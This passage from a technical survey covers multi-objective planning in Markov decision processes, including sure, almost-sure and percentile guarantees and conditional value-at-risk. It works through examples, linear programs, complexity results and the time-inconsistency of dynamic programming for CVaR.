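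The variant also shows that guaranteeing several rewards needs more memory than guaranteeing one. In a game with a single mean payoff, the controller has an optimal memoryless strategy. In the variant, every deterministic memoryless strategy leaves at least one reward at 0. Randomising does not help, because a controller that leaves a state with some fixed probability could stay there forever on some run. To keep both rewards above 0 on every run, the controller has to remember how long it has been in a state.

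### Adding the sure guarantee

As with one reward, Clemente and Raskin first shift all guarantees to 0 and remove the states from which an opponent could break them. For controllers with finite memory, they then change the flow equations in two ways.

- In the switching constraints, maximal winning end components replace the maximal end components. In a winning component, the controller can now keep all rewards above 0 on the same run. As before, every finite-memory strategy that meets the guarantee settles in such a component with probability one.
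- For every maximal winning component $U$ and every reward $i$, the solution must satisfy $\sum_{a \in U} x_a\, w_i(a) > 0$.

They also make the reward constraints strict, to match the definition of the BWC problem.

With one reward, the extra constraint is unnecessary, because the best expected average in a winning component is always positive. With several, the controller could accept a negative average for one reward in one component and make up for it in another. Suppose it can average (10, −1) or (1, 1) in one winning component and (1, 10) in another, and settles in each with probability 1/2. If it chooses (10, −1) in the first component, the overall expectation is (5.5, 4.5), but half the runs have a negative second mean payoff. To satisfy the constraint, it has to mix the two options in the first component so that the second reward's average stays above 0. With roughly equal shares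 of both, its average in that component is close to (5.5, 0), and the overall expectation is close to (3.25, 5).

The strict inequality also forces the controller to settle in every maximal winning component with positive probability, including those that contribute nothing useful. Clemente and Raskin accept this because the probability can be so small that it hardly changes the expected payoffs. The alternative would be to decide in advance which components to use, and there can be exponentially many combinations.

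For controllers with unbounded memory, the equations are the same except that they again allow all maximal end components, winning or losing. The rising-floor strategy of the previous section makes this possible. The controller now keeps one total for each reward and leaves for safety if any total falls too low. The average in each component must still be positive, since otherwise one of the totals would not tend to rise.

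### Two components

Clemente and Raskin illustrate the difference with an MDP that has two end components, $U$ and $V$. At the start, the controller can go to either.

- $U$ is a single state with mean payoffs (5, 15), and it is winning.
- $V$ has expected mean payoffs (15, 5), but it is losing, because an opponent can keep choosing an arrow that pays (30, −60). The controller can move from $V$ to $U$ at any time it passes through one of the states of $V$, but not back.

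Suppose both rewards must be above 0 on every run and above 9 in expectation. A controller with finite memory must settle in $U$ with probability one, so its expected payoffs are (5, 15), and the first is below 9.

A strategy with unbounded memory can choose between the components at random. If it stays in $V$ with probability $q$, its expected payoffs are $5 + 10q$ and $15 - 10q$, which are both above 9 when $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. As $q$ approaches 1/2, the payoffs approach (10, 10). The random choice does not break the guarantee here because each of the two outcomes meets it by itself.

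Without the arrow from $V$ to $U$, an opponent could trap the controller in $V$, so the controller could not enter $V$ even with unbounded memory.

### The best controller for the task system

In the task system, the guarantee applies only to time. All states form a single winning component, because the controller can always move to configuration 1, where no task takes more than 8 units. The planner can therefore ignore the travelling equations and consider only the long-run frequencies. The figures below are calculated from Clemente and Raskin's costs.

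Let $q$ be the share of tasks served in configuration 0. When tasks arrive at random and switches are rare, the mean time is $45q + 5(1 - q)$ and the mean energy is $3q + 15(1 - q)$. The mean time is below 24 if $q$ is below 0.475, so the mean energy can be brought arbitrarily close to 9.3. Matching the configuration to each task would not lower it further, because the extra switches would outweigh the savings.

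A controller can get close to 9.3 and still keep the guarantee. It serves just under 47.5% of tasks in configuration 0, in long blocks, and keeps track of the total time. If the total after a cycle is more than 24 units per task, which is rare with long blocks, it stays in configuration 1 until the average is back down to 24. Each task there takes at most 8 units, so after the switch it gains at least 16 units per task.

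| Controller | Worst-case time | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|
| Always configuration 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Fixed schedule, long blocks | 24 | about 11.31 |
| Long blocks with repairs | 24 | about 9.3 |
| Always configuration 1 | 8 | 15 |

Reacting to the tasks therefore saves about 18% of the energy used by the best fixed schedule, with the same guarantee. The lowest possible energy is also 9.3 for a controller that only has to keep its *expected* time below 24. In this example, nearly all of the extra energy compared with configuration 0 therefore comes from having to be faster on average, and making the limit hold on every run adds almost none.

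### Why the game determines the cost

As with one reward, Clemente and Raskin's algorithm has to solve games to remove the losing states and, for finite memory, to find the maximal winning components. Everything else, including the flow equations, takes polynomial time. Extra expected rewards add only a few linear constraints, but the games become harder to solve with more guarantees.

With several guaranteed rewards, deciding whether the controller can win the game is coNP-complete. If it cannot, the opponent has a memoryless winning strategy. Once that strategy is fixed, only the controller has choices left, and whether any combination of cycles keeps all rewards above 0 can be checked with a linear program similar to the long-run balance equations. If the controller can win, its strategy may need a lot of memory, so there is no obvious short proof that it wins.

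Clemente and Raskin prove that the BWC problem with several rewards is also coNP-complete, for both finite and unbounded memory. It is at least as hard as the game, which is a special case of it, and no harder, because the algorithm takes only polynomial time apart from solving the game.

If only one reward has a guarantee, the problem is in both NP and coNP, however many rewards have expectation thresholds. This case includes the task system and any other problem with a single hard limit and several quantities to optimise. The quasipolynomial algorithms of October 2026 apply here too, since all the games involved have a single reward. They do not extend to an arbitrary number of guarantees unless every problem in NP and coNP has a quasipolynomial algorithm. But Clemente and Raskin note that their method runs in pseudo-polynomial time when the number of guaranteed rewards is fixed.

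The planner can also get a strategy from a solution of the flow equations by simple division, but not from the values of a mean-payoff game. Dorfman and Zwick point out that finding optimal strategies becomes easy if the planner knows each state's value and its bias, which measures the advantage of starting there after the long-run average is subtracted. But no polynomial-time method is known for computing the values and biases together.

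The game is difficult to solve because it treats chance as an opponent. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this difficulty by requiring only that the guarantee hold with a given probability. Their algorithms run in polynomial time for most versions of that problem.

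## Guarantees with probability one or with a stated probability

A guarantee that only has to hold with probability one is computationally much easier to handle than a sure one. With several mean payoffs, the BWC problem is coNP-complete, but Clemente and Raskin show that the beyond almost-sure (BAS) problem is in P. A planner can relax the guarantee further and require it on only, say, 95% of runs. The running time then stays polynomial in the size of the MDP, but with several rewards it can grow exponentially in their number, depending on how the planner formulates the requirement.

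### No conflict inside an end component

In the constructed example from the section on long-run averages, the risky action yields 5 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, and a controller with a sure guarantee has to make up for any losses. If the guarantee only has to hold with probability one, the controller can take the risky action forever, and by the law of large numbers its mean payoff will be 3.4 with probability one. The planner could then raise the guarantee to any level below 3.4, whereas no sure guarantee of 1 or more is possible.

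The same holds in every end component, including when there are several rewards. Clemente and Raskin prove that if the controller can exceed a vector of mean payoffs in expectation while staying inside the component, it can also exceed that vector with probability one. It does so by visiting the regions of the component in turn, as in the previous section.

In the task system, for example, long blocks of fixed length are enough to keep the mean time below 24 with probability one, at the lowest possible energy. The machine no longer has to track the total time and make repairs.

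This is also why the planner does not have to solve a game for an almost-sure guarantee. It only has to compute which averages are possible in each end component, and linear programming is enough for that. A sure guarantee does require solving a game, to find every state from which an opponent could break it.

### One constraint per component

Different end components can still conflict, because a good run in one does not make up for a bad run in another. The planner therefore adds one constraint to the flow equations of the previous section. For every maximal end component $C$ and every reward $i$ with guarantee $\mu_i$,

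$$\sum_{a \in C} x_a\, w_i(a) \ge \mu_i \sum_{a \in C} x_a.$$

The sum on the right is the probability of settling in $C$. Dividing by it shows that the average reward in $C$ must be at least $\mu_i$.

In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Chatterjee and colleagues solve this version of the problem for guarantees of the form "at least $\mu_i$". Clemente and Raskin use the same equations as for sure guarantees with unbounded memory, which require averages strictly above 0, but skip the step that removes losing states.

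Taken literally, their strict inequality is too strong because it applies to every maximal end component. Suppose the controller can stay in one state and lose 1 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step forever. Moving is a solution, but the constraint for the first state is $-x > 0$, which no frequency $x$ satisfies. The planner can fix this in polynomial time. It first rules out settling in components where no strategy keeps all averages above 0, then removes the states from which the controller cannot reach the other components with probability one. The weak inequality avoids the problem because an unused component satisfies it as $0 \ge 0$.

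With a single reward, the planner only has to rule out the components whose best average is too low and then maximise the expectation as usual. A deterministic memoryless strategy is enough. In the game with components A, B and C, the best average is 4 for any almost-sure guarantee below 4, compared with 3 for a sure guarantee of 0 with finite memory.

### What a sure guarantee rules out

The previous section described an MDP with two components. In $U$ the mean payoffs are (5, 15). In $V$ the expected mean payoffs are (15, 5), but an opponent could keep choosing an arrow that pays (30, −60). Clemente and Raskin now delete the arrow from $V$ to $U$, so a controller that enters $V$ can never leave. Both mean payoffs must be above 0.

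| Guarantee | Arrow from $V$ to $U$ | Memory | Expected mean payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | present | finite | (5, 15) |
| Sure | present | unbounded | close to any mixture of (5, 15) and (15, 5) |
| Sure | deleted | finite or unbounded | (5, 15) |
| Almost sure | present or deleted | finite | any mixture of (5, 15) and (15, 5) |

The sure guarantee now rules out $V$. Under an almost-sure guarantee, however, the controller can toss a fair coin to choose between the components and get (10, 10), because the runs on which $V$ turns out badly have total probability zero.

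The coin toss balances the two rewards only on average. Requiring the first reward to be at least 6 with probability one would rule out $U$, even though the mixture's expected first reward is 10.

An almost-sure guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the model. If the true probability of the transition with reward (30, −60) were high enough, the second average in $V$ would be negative, and the guarantee would fail on almost every run that settles in $V$.

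### When finite memory is enough

Finite memory suffices for BAS problems with strict inequalities. If the mean payoffs only have to equal or exceed their thresholds, the problem is still in P, but the controller may need unbounded memory.

In the previous section's example, two states give rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moving between them gives no reward. Suppose that both mean payoffs should be at least 1/2. A controller with finite memory misses this target with probability one, because it either stops moving, which leaves one mean payoff at 0, or spends a fixed share of its time moving, which keeps the sum of the two below 1. A controller with a counter can stay in one state for 1 step, then in the other for 2, then in the first for 3, and so on. Moves then take up a vanishing share of the time, and both mean payoffs tend to 1/2.

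The stays must not grow too quickly. If each stay were twice as long as the one before, both mean payoffs would be only one third, as in the first section's example of a running average that never converges.

### Joint and conjunctive requirements

A guarantee sometimes cannot hold with probability one. In the example solved by hand in the previous section, the controller can reach component B with probability at most 1/2, and it earns the first reward only in B. No strategy can therefore keep that reward above 0 with probability one, but a strategy can keep it above 0.2 with probability 45% by settling in B with at least that probability.

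With several rewards, there are two ways to state such a requirement. A joint requirement sets one probability for meeting all the thresholds on the same run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\sigma\left[f_1 \ge \mu_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } f_n \ge \mu_n\right] \ge \alpha.$$

A conjunctive requirement sets a separate probability for each threshold:

$$\mathbb{P}_\sigma\left[f_i \ge \mu_i\right] \ge \alpha_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

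If all the probabilities are one, or if there is only one reward, the two are the same.

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a download service. The provider promises free users an expected speed of 1 Mbps, with at least 0.8 Mbps on 60% of connections. It promises premium users an expected speed of 10 Mbps, with at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%. It may have to rent extra servers to keep these promises, and it wants to maximise premium revenue minus rental costs. A single joint requirement cannot express these promises because their percentages differ.

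### Splitting the runs into classes

A joint requirement only separates the runs that meet all the thresholds from the rest, but a conjunctive requirement depends on which thresholds each run meets. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore copy the long-run variables for every subset $N$ of the rewards. The variable $x_{a,N}$ is the frequency of action $a$ on runs that commit to the thresholds in $N$, and $y_{s,N}$ is the probability of switching to the settled mode in state $s$ and committing to those thresholds.

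The travelling actions need no copies, because the controller commits only when it settles. The switching and balance constraints now apply to each class separately, and the expected rewards are sums over all classes. Two groups of constraints express the requirement. In every maximal end component $C$, each class must keep its commitments:

$$\sum_{a \in C} x_{a,N}\, w_i(a) \ge \mu_i \sum_{a \in C} x_{a,N} \quad \text{for every } i \in N.$$

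Enough runs must also commit to each threshold:

$$\sum_{N \ni i} \sum_{a} x_{a,N} \ge \alpha_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The commitment constraint applies only to the average over the class, but the controller can ensure that individual runs satisfy it too. Once the controller has settled with commitment $N$, it plays the actions of that class with the given frequencies and moves between separate regions more and more rarely. With probability one, every run in the class then has exactly the average in the constraint.

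For the converse, Chatterjee and colleagues must show that every strategy gives a solution of the program. They sort the strategy's runs by which thresholds the runs eventually meet. This could distort the transition probabilities, because a class may contain only runs with unusually favorable outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 1/2. The runs on which it does so $k$ times in a row have probability at most $2^{-k}$, so a class with positive probability cannot consist of runs on which this continues forever. In the long run, the transition frequencies in each class therefore match the model's probabilities, and the balance equations hold.

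The program needs a class for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ rewards, so it grows exponentially with $n$, though only polynomially with the size of the MDP. Twenty rewards need over a million classes. The planner can sometimes leave out classes that are impossible. The download service has three thresholds and so would need eight classes, but a premium connection that reaches 8 Mbps also reaches 5, so six are enough. A joint requirement always needs just two classes, so that problem is also polynomial in the number of rewards.

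Earlier methods used one linear program for each component and another to combine the results. With a single program, the planner can directly maximise any weighted sum of the expected rewards, or fix the expectations and maximise one of the probabilities.

### An example with three kinds of run

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two rewards. The controller starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the left component with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the start, and the other leads to the right component. Every step in the left component gives a reward of (4, 0). The right component has two states. Staying in the first gives (1, 0) per step, staying in the second gives (0, 1), and moving between them gives no reward.

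The expected mean payoffs must be at least 1.1 and 0.5. Each reward must also have a mean payoff of at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.8.

These numbers leave the controller no freedom in how to divide the runs.

1. The two expectations must add up to at least 1.6. The rewards add up to 4 per step on the left and to at most 1 on the right, so at least 20% of runs must settle on the left.
2. Runs on the left miss the second threshold, so at most 20% may settle there. The share is therefore exactly 20%.
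3. The first threshold must hold on 80% of runs, so at least 60% must meet it on the right. They must meet the second threshold too, which is possible only by splitting the time equally between the two states.
4. The left component contributes nothing to the second expectation. To bring it up to 0.5, the remaining 20% of runs must earn (0, 1), and no more than 60% can earn (0.5, 0.5).

| Thresholds met | Probability | Long-run behaviour | Mean payoffs |
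|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.2 | Stay in the left component | (4, 0) |
| Both | 0.6 | Divide the time on the right equally | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Second only | 0.2 | Stay in the second state on the right | (0, 1) |

The expectations are $0.2 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$ and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.5$, as required. Giving every run 0.5 of the second reward would not work, even though 0.5 is both its threshold and its required expectation.

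To produce these runs, the controller first tries to go left with probability 0.4 and succeeds half the time. If the attempt fails, it goes right. Once there, it commits to both thresholds with probability 0.75 and to the second alone with probability 0.25.

In this example, no strategy with these expectations can meet both thresholds on more than 60% of runs. A joint requirement of 80% would therefore have no solution, although the conjunctive requirement of 80% for each threshold has one.

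### Randomisation and memory

Even with one reward, the controller may have to randomise when the required probability is strictly between 0 and 1. In another example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the mean payoff must be at least 1 with probability at least 55%, and its expected value must be at least 3. The controller has to stay in its first component with probability between 0.1 and 2/3. Payoffs that fit these figures are 2 per step if it stays and, if it leaves, an equal chance of receiving 10 at every step or 0 at every step. If the controller stays with probability $p$, its mean payoff is at least 1 with probability $(1 + p)/2$ and has expected value $5 - 3p$.

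As in the previous section's coin-toss example, a controller that lacks randomisation or memory either stays with probability one or leaves with probability one, and neither outcome is enough. The controller therefore has to make a random decision once and remember it.

With these payoffs, the best expectation is 5 if the controller has to reach 1 with probability 50% or less, 4.7 for 55%, 2.3 for 95% and 2 for 100%. Each percentage point above 50 costs 0.06. (A requirement of this type on a single reward is a limit on its value-at-risk, the outcome at a chosen quantile.)

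The table gives Chatterjee and colleagues' results for all the variants. With several rewards, the memory figures apply to controllers that may miss each threshold by an arbitrarily small amount. A controller that must meet the thresholds exactly may need an unbounded counter.

| Requirement | Planning time | Memory values that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, probability one | polynomial | 1, without randomisation |
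| One reward, stated probability | polynomial | 2 |
| $n$ rewards, probability one | polynomial | 2 |
| $n$ rewards, joint | polynomial | 3 |
| $n$ rewards, conjunctive | exponential in $n$ only | $2^n + 1$ |
| $n$ rewards, joint and conjunctive | exponential in $n$ only | $2^{n+1} + 1$ |

The controller needs one memory value while travelling and one for each class in which it may settle, so four are enough in the example with three kinds of run. This holds if the controller can randomize its memory updates as well as its actions. If it can randomize only its actions, finite memory is still enough, but the controller may need more memory values.

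### Is the exponential cost necessary?

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that problems combining a joint requirement with conjunctive ones have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. The proof is by reduction from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause of a logical formula true.

Suppose the formula has $m$ variables. The controller cycles through $m$ states and in each one chooses "true" or "false" for a different variable. Each of the $2m$ possible choices has a reward that counts how often the controller makes it, and each clause has a reward that counts the choices that make the clause true.

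1. The conjunctive requirement is that each choice has a frequency of at least $1/m$ with probability at least 1/2. The controller visits each variable once every $m$ steps, so "true" and "false" cannot both reach $1/m$ on the same run. Each must therefore do so on exactly half the runs, and with probability one the controller sticks to one value per variable, apart from a negligible share of rounds.
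2. The joint requirement is that all the clause rewards are at least $1/m$ with probability at least 1/2. On such a run, the values that the controller sticks to make every clause true.

If the requirements have a solution, so does the formula. If the formula has a solution, the controller can meet the requirements by tossing a coin at the start and playing either that solution or its exact opposite forever.

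The proof relies on having both kinds of requirement at once, and Chatterjee and colleagues left the exact complexity of the conjunctive problem open. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem, in which the controller must reach several targets, each with more than a stated probability, and also satisfy a sure logical requirement. The algorithm works only on an MDP that the planner has already cleaned in a preliminary step. The result also applies to reaching targets, not to mean payoffs, and it relies on strict thresholds.

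The exponential cost may not matter much in practice, since most planners have only a handful of rewards.

### Percentile queries

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, independently studied how to meet several probability requirements at once, with no expectation to optimise. For instance, a commuter might want to arrive within one time limit on half of all days and within a longer one on 95% of days, while keeping fuel consumption below some level on half of all days.

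For mean payoffs, their algorithm uses the fact that if the controller can jointly meet a set of thresholds with positive probability while staying inside an end component, it can also do so with probability one. For each component, the algorithm therefore looks for the largest sets of thresholds that a single strategy can meet. A linear program then determines how often the controller should settle in each component and which of these strategies it should use there. As with the program of Chatterjee and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the number of requirements.

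If a controller only has to satisfy the percentile query, it is safe to consider only the largest sets of thresholds, since meeting an extra threshold does no harm. If it must also reach a given expected payoff, this restriction can exclude the solution. In the example with three kinds of run, the controller can meet both thresholds with probability one by going right, but its expected payoffs are then (0.5, 0.5), and the first reward requires 1.1. To reach 1.1, 20% of runs must settle on the left, and another 20% must settle on the right and miss the first threshold, although they could meet both there.

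Percentile queries can also require unbounded memory. In the example where moves between two states pay nothing, suppose each of the two rewards must have a mean payoff of at least 1/2 with probability 0.6. The two probabilities add up to 1.2, so both rewards must reach 1/2 together on at least 20% of runs. As shown above, a finite-memory controller does this with probability zero.

If the mean payoff is defined as the upper limit of the running average, the problem also becomes polynomial in the number of requirements. The controller can then cycle through the rewards, optimizing one at a time and making each phase much longer than all earlier phases combined. At the end of each phase, the running average of the current reward is close to its best possible value, so every reward reaches its best value in the upper limit. But this definition is poorly suited to a service that has to work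 all the time, because each average may fall far below that value while the controller optimizes the other rewards.

The problem is harder for other payoffs. For discounted sums, Randour and colleagues can answer queries only up to a small margin of error, since an exact method would settle a long-standing open problem. For the cost of reaching a target, they have an algorithm that works if no weight is negative. If weights can be positive or negative, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, even when there are only four rewards and the required probability is one.

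The proof encodes a simple computer with two counters. The controller simulates its program, and the running totals of the four rewards store each counter's value and its negative. At certain steps, a random event may interrupt the simulation for a check. If the controller has misreported a counter, one total stays above its limit when the run reaches the target. Otherwise, the controller can bring all the totals within their limits. Any misreport therefore gives the controller a positive probability of failing. If it reports the counters correctly throughout, it fails only if the program halts, because the run then never reaches the target. The controller can therefore succeed exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general.

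Mean payoffs avoid this difficulty because the totals built up while travelling do not affect them. The linear programs for mean payoffs rely heavily on this property, according to *Multi-weighted Markov Decision Processes with Reachability Objectives* (2018), which therefore develops different techniques to combine BWC guarantees with percentile queries for costs to a target.

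## Controlling the average of the worst outcomes

A requirement such as "at least 1 with probability 55%" limits how often runs may fall short, but not by how much. In the previous section's example, half of the runs that leave the first component earn 10 per step and the other half earn 0. If the second half earned −1,000 per step instead, the same strategies would still meet the 55% requirement. The worst case has the opposite weakness, because a single terrible run determines it, however improbable.

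Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean outcome over the worst fraction $p$ of runs, so it depends on both the size and the probability of losses. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) shows how to plan with CVaR for mean payoffs and for payoffs that depend only on where the run ends.

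### From the worst case to the mean

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that the payoff $X$ is at most $r$. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level $p$ is the quantile

$$\text{VaR}_p(X) = \sup\{r : F(r) \le p\}.$$

Requiring a payoff of at least $v$ with probability 95% is the same as requiring $\text{VaR}_{0.05} \ge v$.

To get the CVaR, line up all runs from worst to best, take the first $p$ of the total probability and average the payoffs. If no single payoff has positive probability, this is the mean of all payoffs up to the quantile. Otherwise, many runs may share the quantile's payoff, and only some of them belong to the worst $p$. With $v = \text{VaR}_p(X)$, the definition is therefore

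$$\text{CVaR}_p(X) = \frac{1}{p}\Big( \mathbb{P}[X < v]\cdot\mathbb{E}[X \mid X < v] + \big(p - \mathbb{P}[X < v]\big)\, v \Big).$$

The second term is the correction. Suppose that half of the runs have payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half pay exactly 2. For $p = 3/4$, the quantile is 2. No run pays more than that, so averaging everything up to the quantile would include every run and give 1.25. But the worst three quarters of the runs consist of the lower half, with a mean of 1/2, and only half of those that pay 2, so their mean is 1.

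When $p = 1$, CVaR is the expectation. As $p$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest level that the payoff meets or exceeds with probability one. This is the almost-sure version of the worst case, so a set of runs with total probability zero still doesn't affect it.

The commuter example from the first section illustrates the whole range. The worst outcomes are the longest travel times, and the figures below follow from the probabilities given in that section.

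| Strategy | Mean of all journeys | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Train, waiting as long as it takes | 37.44 | 41.44 | 45.44 | 49.44 |
| Train, then bicycle after three delays | 37.45 | 41.53 | 46.3 | 58 |

The car has the best mean, the train has the best average over the worst 10% of journeys, and the bicycle has the best average over the worst 1%. In every column, endless waiting beats keeping the bicycle in reserve, although of the two only the reserve strategy guarantees arrival within an hour. The reserve strategy does better only when the average is taken over the worst 1 in 225,000 journeys or fewer. A limit on CVaR is therefore a poor substitute for a deadline that must always hold.

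### A linear program for the tail

In Křetínský and Meggendorfer's main example, the controller chooses once between two actions. One always gives a reward of 5. The other gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward must be at least 6, and the mean reward over the worst 5% of runs must be at least 2.

| Probability of gambling | Expectation | 5% quantile | Mean of the worst 5% |
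|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Neither action alone meets both requirements, but gambling with probability 1/4 does. 2.5% of all runs then pay 0. The worst 5% consist of these and an equal number of runs that pay 5, so their mean is 2.5. In the third row, the quantile is still 5 although every run in the worst 5% pays nothing, so the quantile indicates little about the tail.

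The strategy determines which runs are among the worst, so the planner cannot write the CVaR requirement directly as a linear constraint. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore guess the quantile $t$. When the payoff depends only on the final state, $t$ must be one of the final payoffs, so the planner can try them all.

For each guess, the planner solves a linear program. Its travelling equations are those of the flow method for several rewards. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ending in state $s$, $r(s)$ the payoff there, and $z_s$ the part of $x_s$ that belongs to the worst $p$. The additional constraints are

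$$z_s = x_s \text{ if } r(s) < t, \qquad 0 \le z_s \le x_s \text{ if } r(s) = t, \qquad z_s = 0 \text{ if } r(s) > t,$$

$$\sum_s z_s = p, \qquad \sum_s z_s\, r(s) \ge p\,c, \qquad \sum_s x_s\, r(s) \ge e,$$

where $c$ is the required CVaR and $e$ the required expectation.

In the example, let $w$ be the probability of gambling.

- With $t = 5$, the worst 5% contain all runs that pay 0, which have probability $w/10$, and enough runs that pay 5 to fill the rest. The CVaR constraint is $5(0.05 - w/10) \ge 0.05 \times 2$, or $w \le 0.3$. The expectation is $5 + 4w$, so $w$ must be at least 0.25. Every value in between is a solution.
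- With $t = 0$, every run in the worst 5% pays 0, so the CVaR is too low.
- With $t = 10$, at most 5% of runs could pay less than 10, but even constant gambling leaves 10% below that.

For mean payoffs, the planner first replaces each maximal end component with a final state whose reward is the component's best long-run average, which the controller can achieve there with probability one. With a single reward function, planning therefore takes polynomial time for any combination of limits on the expectation, the quantile and the CVaR.

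In a mean-payoff version of the example, the controller can stay where it earns 5 per step or leave for the gamble at any time. As in the earlier coin-toss examples, it has to decide once, at random, and remember the decision. Two memory values are enough if the controller can also update its memory at random.

Without random updates, it may need far more. Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds with probability only $2^{-20}$. To leave on a quarter of all runs, the controller would have to count about 300,000 attempts and then stop trying. A controller with random updates can instead give up with probability $3 \times 2^{-20}$ after each failed attempt. Giving up is then three times as likely as leaving, so it leaves on about a quarter of the runs without counting.

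### Why a coin toss can make the tail worse

Choosing between two strategies with a fair coin at the start gives the average of their expected rewards, but not necessarily the average of their CVaRs. In the example, the two actions have 5% CVaRs of 5 and 0, but choosing between them this way gives a 5% CVaR of 0 rather than the average, 2.5.

The coin toss can even have a lower CVaR than either action. With $p = 0.2$, each action has a CVaR of 5, since the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes is half zeros and half tens. Under a fair coin toss, 5% of all runs pay 0, and fives replace the tens in the remaining 15% of the tail, so the mean of the worst fifth is 3.75. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that the CVaR of a mixture is never above the corresponding average of the CVaRs. Randomising therefore cannot help a planner who has only a CVaR requirement and one reward, and a deterministic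 memoryless strategy is enough.

Mixing within a run has the opposite effect. Consider two independent gambles like the one above. If an investor tosses a coin to choose one of them, the 5% CVaR is still 0. Splitting the stake equally between them raises it to 4, because the investor then gets nothing only if both fail, which has probability 1%. The same principle applies to mean payoffs. If the controller visits the regions of an end component in turn, as described earlier, every reward's CVaR is at least as high as if it picked one region at random.

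### Several rewards

With several rewards, a controller can no longer avoid the conflict between randomising for one reward and not randomising for another. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this conflict to prove that planning with CVaR requirements is NP-hard. They reduce from 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem from the previous section with exactly three literals (variables or their negations) in each clause.

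1. Every run begins by picking one of the formula's variables at random, and the controller chooses "true" or "false" for it.
2. With probability 1/2, the run then moves to a random clause that this choice satisfies and earns 1 in that clause's reward. Every clause must have at least a small positive expected reward.
3. Otherwise, the run enters a test with a separate reward for the variable. One of the two values pays 5 and the other pays the gamble from the example.

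Without the test, the controller could toss a coin for every variable and reach all the clauses, even if no single assignment satisfies them. The test prevents this because always choosing the same value gives a 20% CVaR of 5, while any mixture of the two values gives less. The planner sets the CVaR requirement so that only a controller that always chooses the same value for each variable can meet it, and those choices then form a satisfying assignment.

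The level $p$ has to include all the runs that skip the variable's test, which earn 0 in its reward, as well as the worst fifth of those that take it. With three variables, for example, $p$ is 26/30 and the required CVaR is 5/26. (The constants printed in the proof omit some of the runs that earn 0, but adjusting them repairs the argument.)

| Problem | Planning time | Strategy that suffices |
|---|---|---|
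| One reward, one requirement | polynomial | memoryless, without randomisation |
| One reward, several requirements | polynomial | randomised, 2 memory values |
| Several rewards that depend on the final state | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of rewards | randomised, 2 memory values |
| Several mean payoffs, with limits on CVaR and expectation | NP-hard, in PSPACE | randomised, possibly unbounded memory |
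| The same, with limits on quantiles too | NP-hard, solvable in exponential space | randomised, possibly unbounded memory |

When payoffs depend on the final state, a list of the quantiles, one for each reward, is a certificate that a linear program can check. With mean payoffs, the controller can trade one reward against another inside a component, so the quantiles no longer come from a fixed list. Křetínský and Meggendorfer conjecture that these quantiles still have short descriptions. If so, the problem with limits only on CVaR is NP-complete for mean payoffs too.

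### Why planning one step at a time fails

The payoffs discussed so far depend only on where a run ends or settles. Total and discounted rewards build up during the run. Planners usually maximise the expectation of these rewards by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end and choosing the best action in each state without regard to the rest of the model. This method can give the wrong action when the objective is CVaR.

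*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single decision. The run starts in state A or B with equal probability. In A, the controller chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. In B, the controller always gets 10.

Suppose the controller wants to maximise the mean over the worst three quarters of runs. Before the start, the better plan is to take 0 in A, which gives a mean of 3.33, compared with 0 for the gamble. Once the run has reached A, the same criterion favours the gamble, which gives 20, compared with 0 for taking the 0. From the start, most of the wins lie outside the worst three quarters because runs through B make up much of that group. In A, runs through B are no longer possible, so more of the wins count towards the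 mean.

A controller that re-optimizes on reaching A would therefore abandon its original plan. This is called time inconsistency. The right action in A depends on what would have happened in B, a state the run never visited.

### Tracking the risk level

One proposed remedy starts from a second way of writing CVaR. Suppose an opponent can change the probabilities of the runs, multiplying each by at most $1/p$. The lowest expectation the opponent can force is the CVaR, because its best strategy is to put all the probability on the worst fraction $p$ of runs.

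The opponent can also act in stages, first moving probability between A and B and then changing the probabilities within each. If it raises the probability of A by a factor of $\xi$, the risk level there changes from $p$ to $p\xi$, because the opponent has used part of its power. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding this risk level to the state and using dynamic programming on the pairs of state and risk level. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid, and one calculation seemed to give the best strategy for every initial level. Several later algorithms built on the idea.

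Hau and colleagues show that the dynamic program can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their example with $p = 1/2$, taking 0 in A gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best value is 0, but the dynamic program gives 4.

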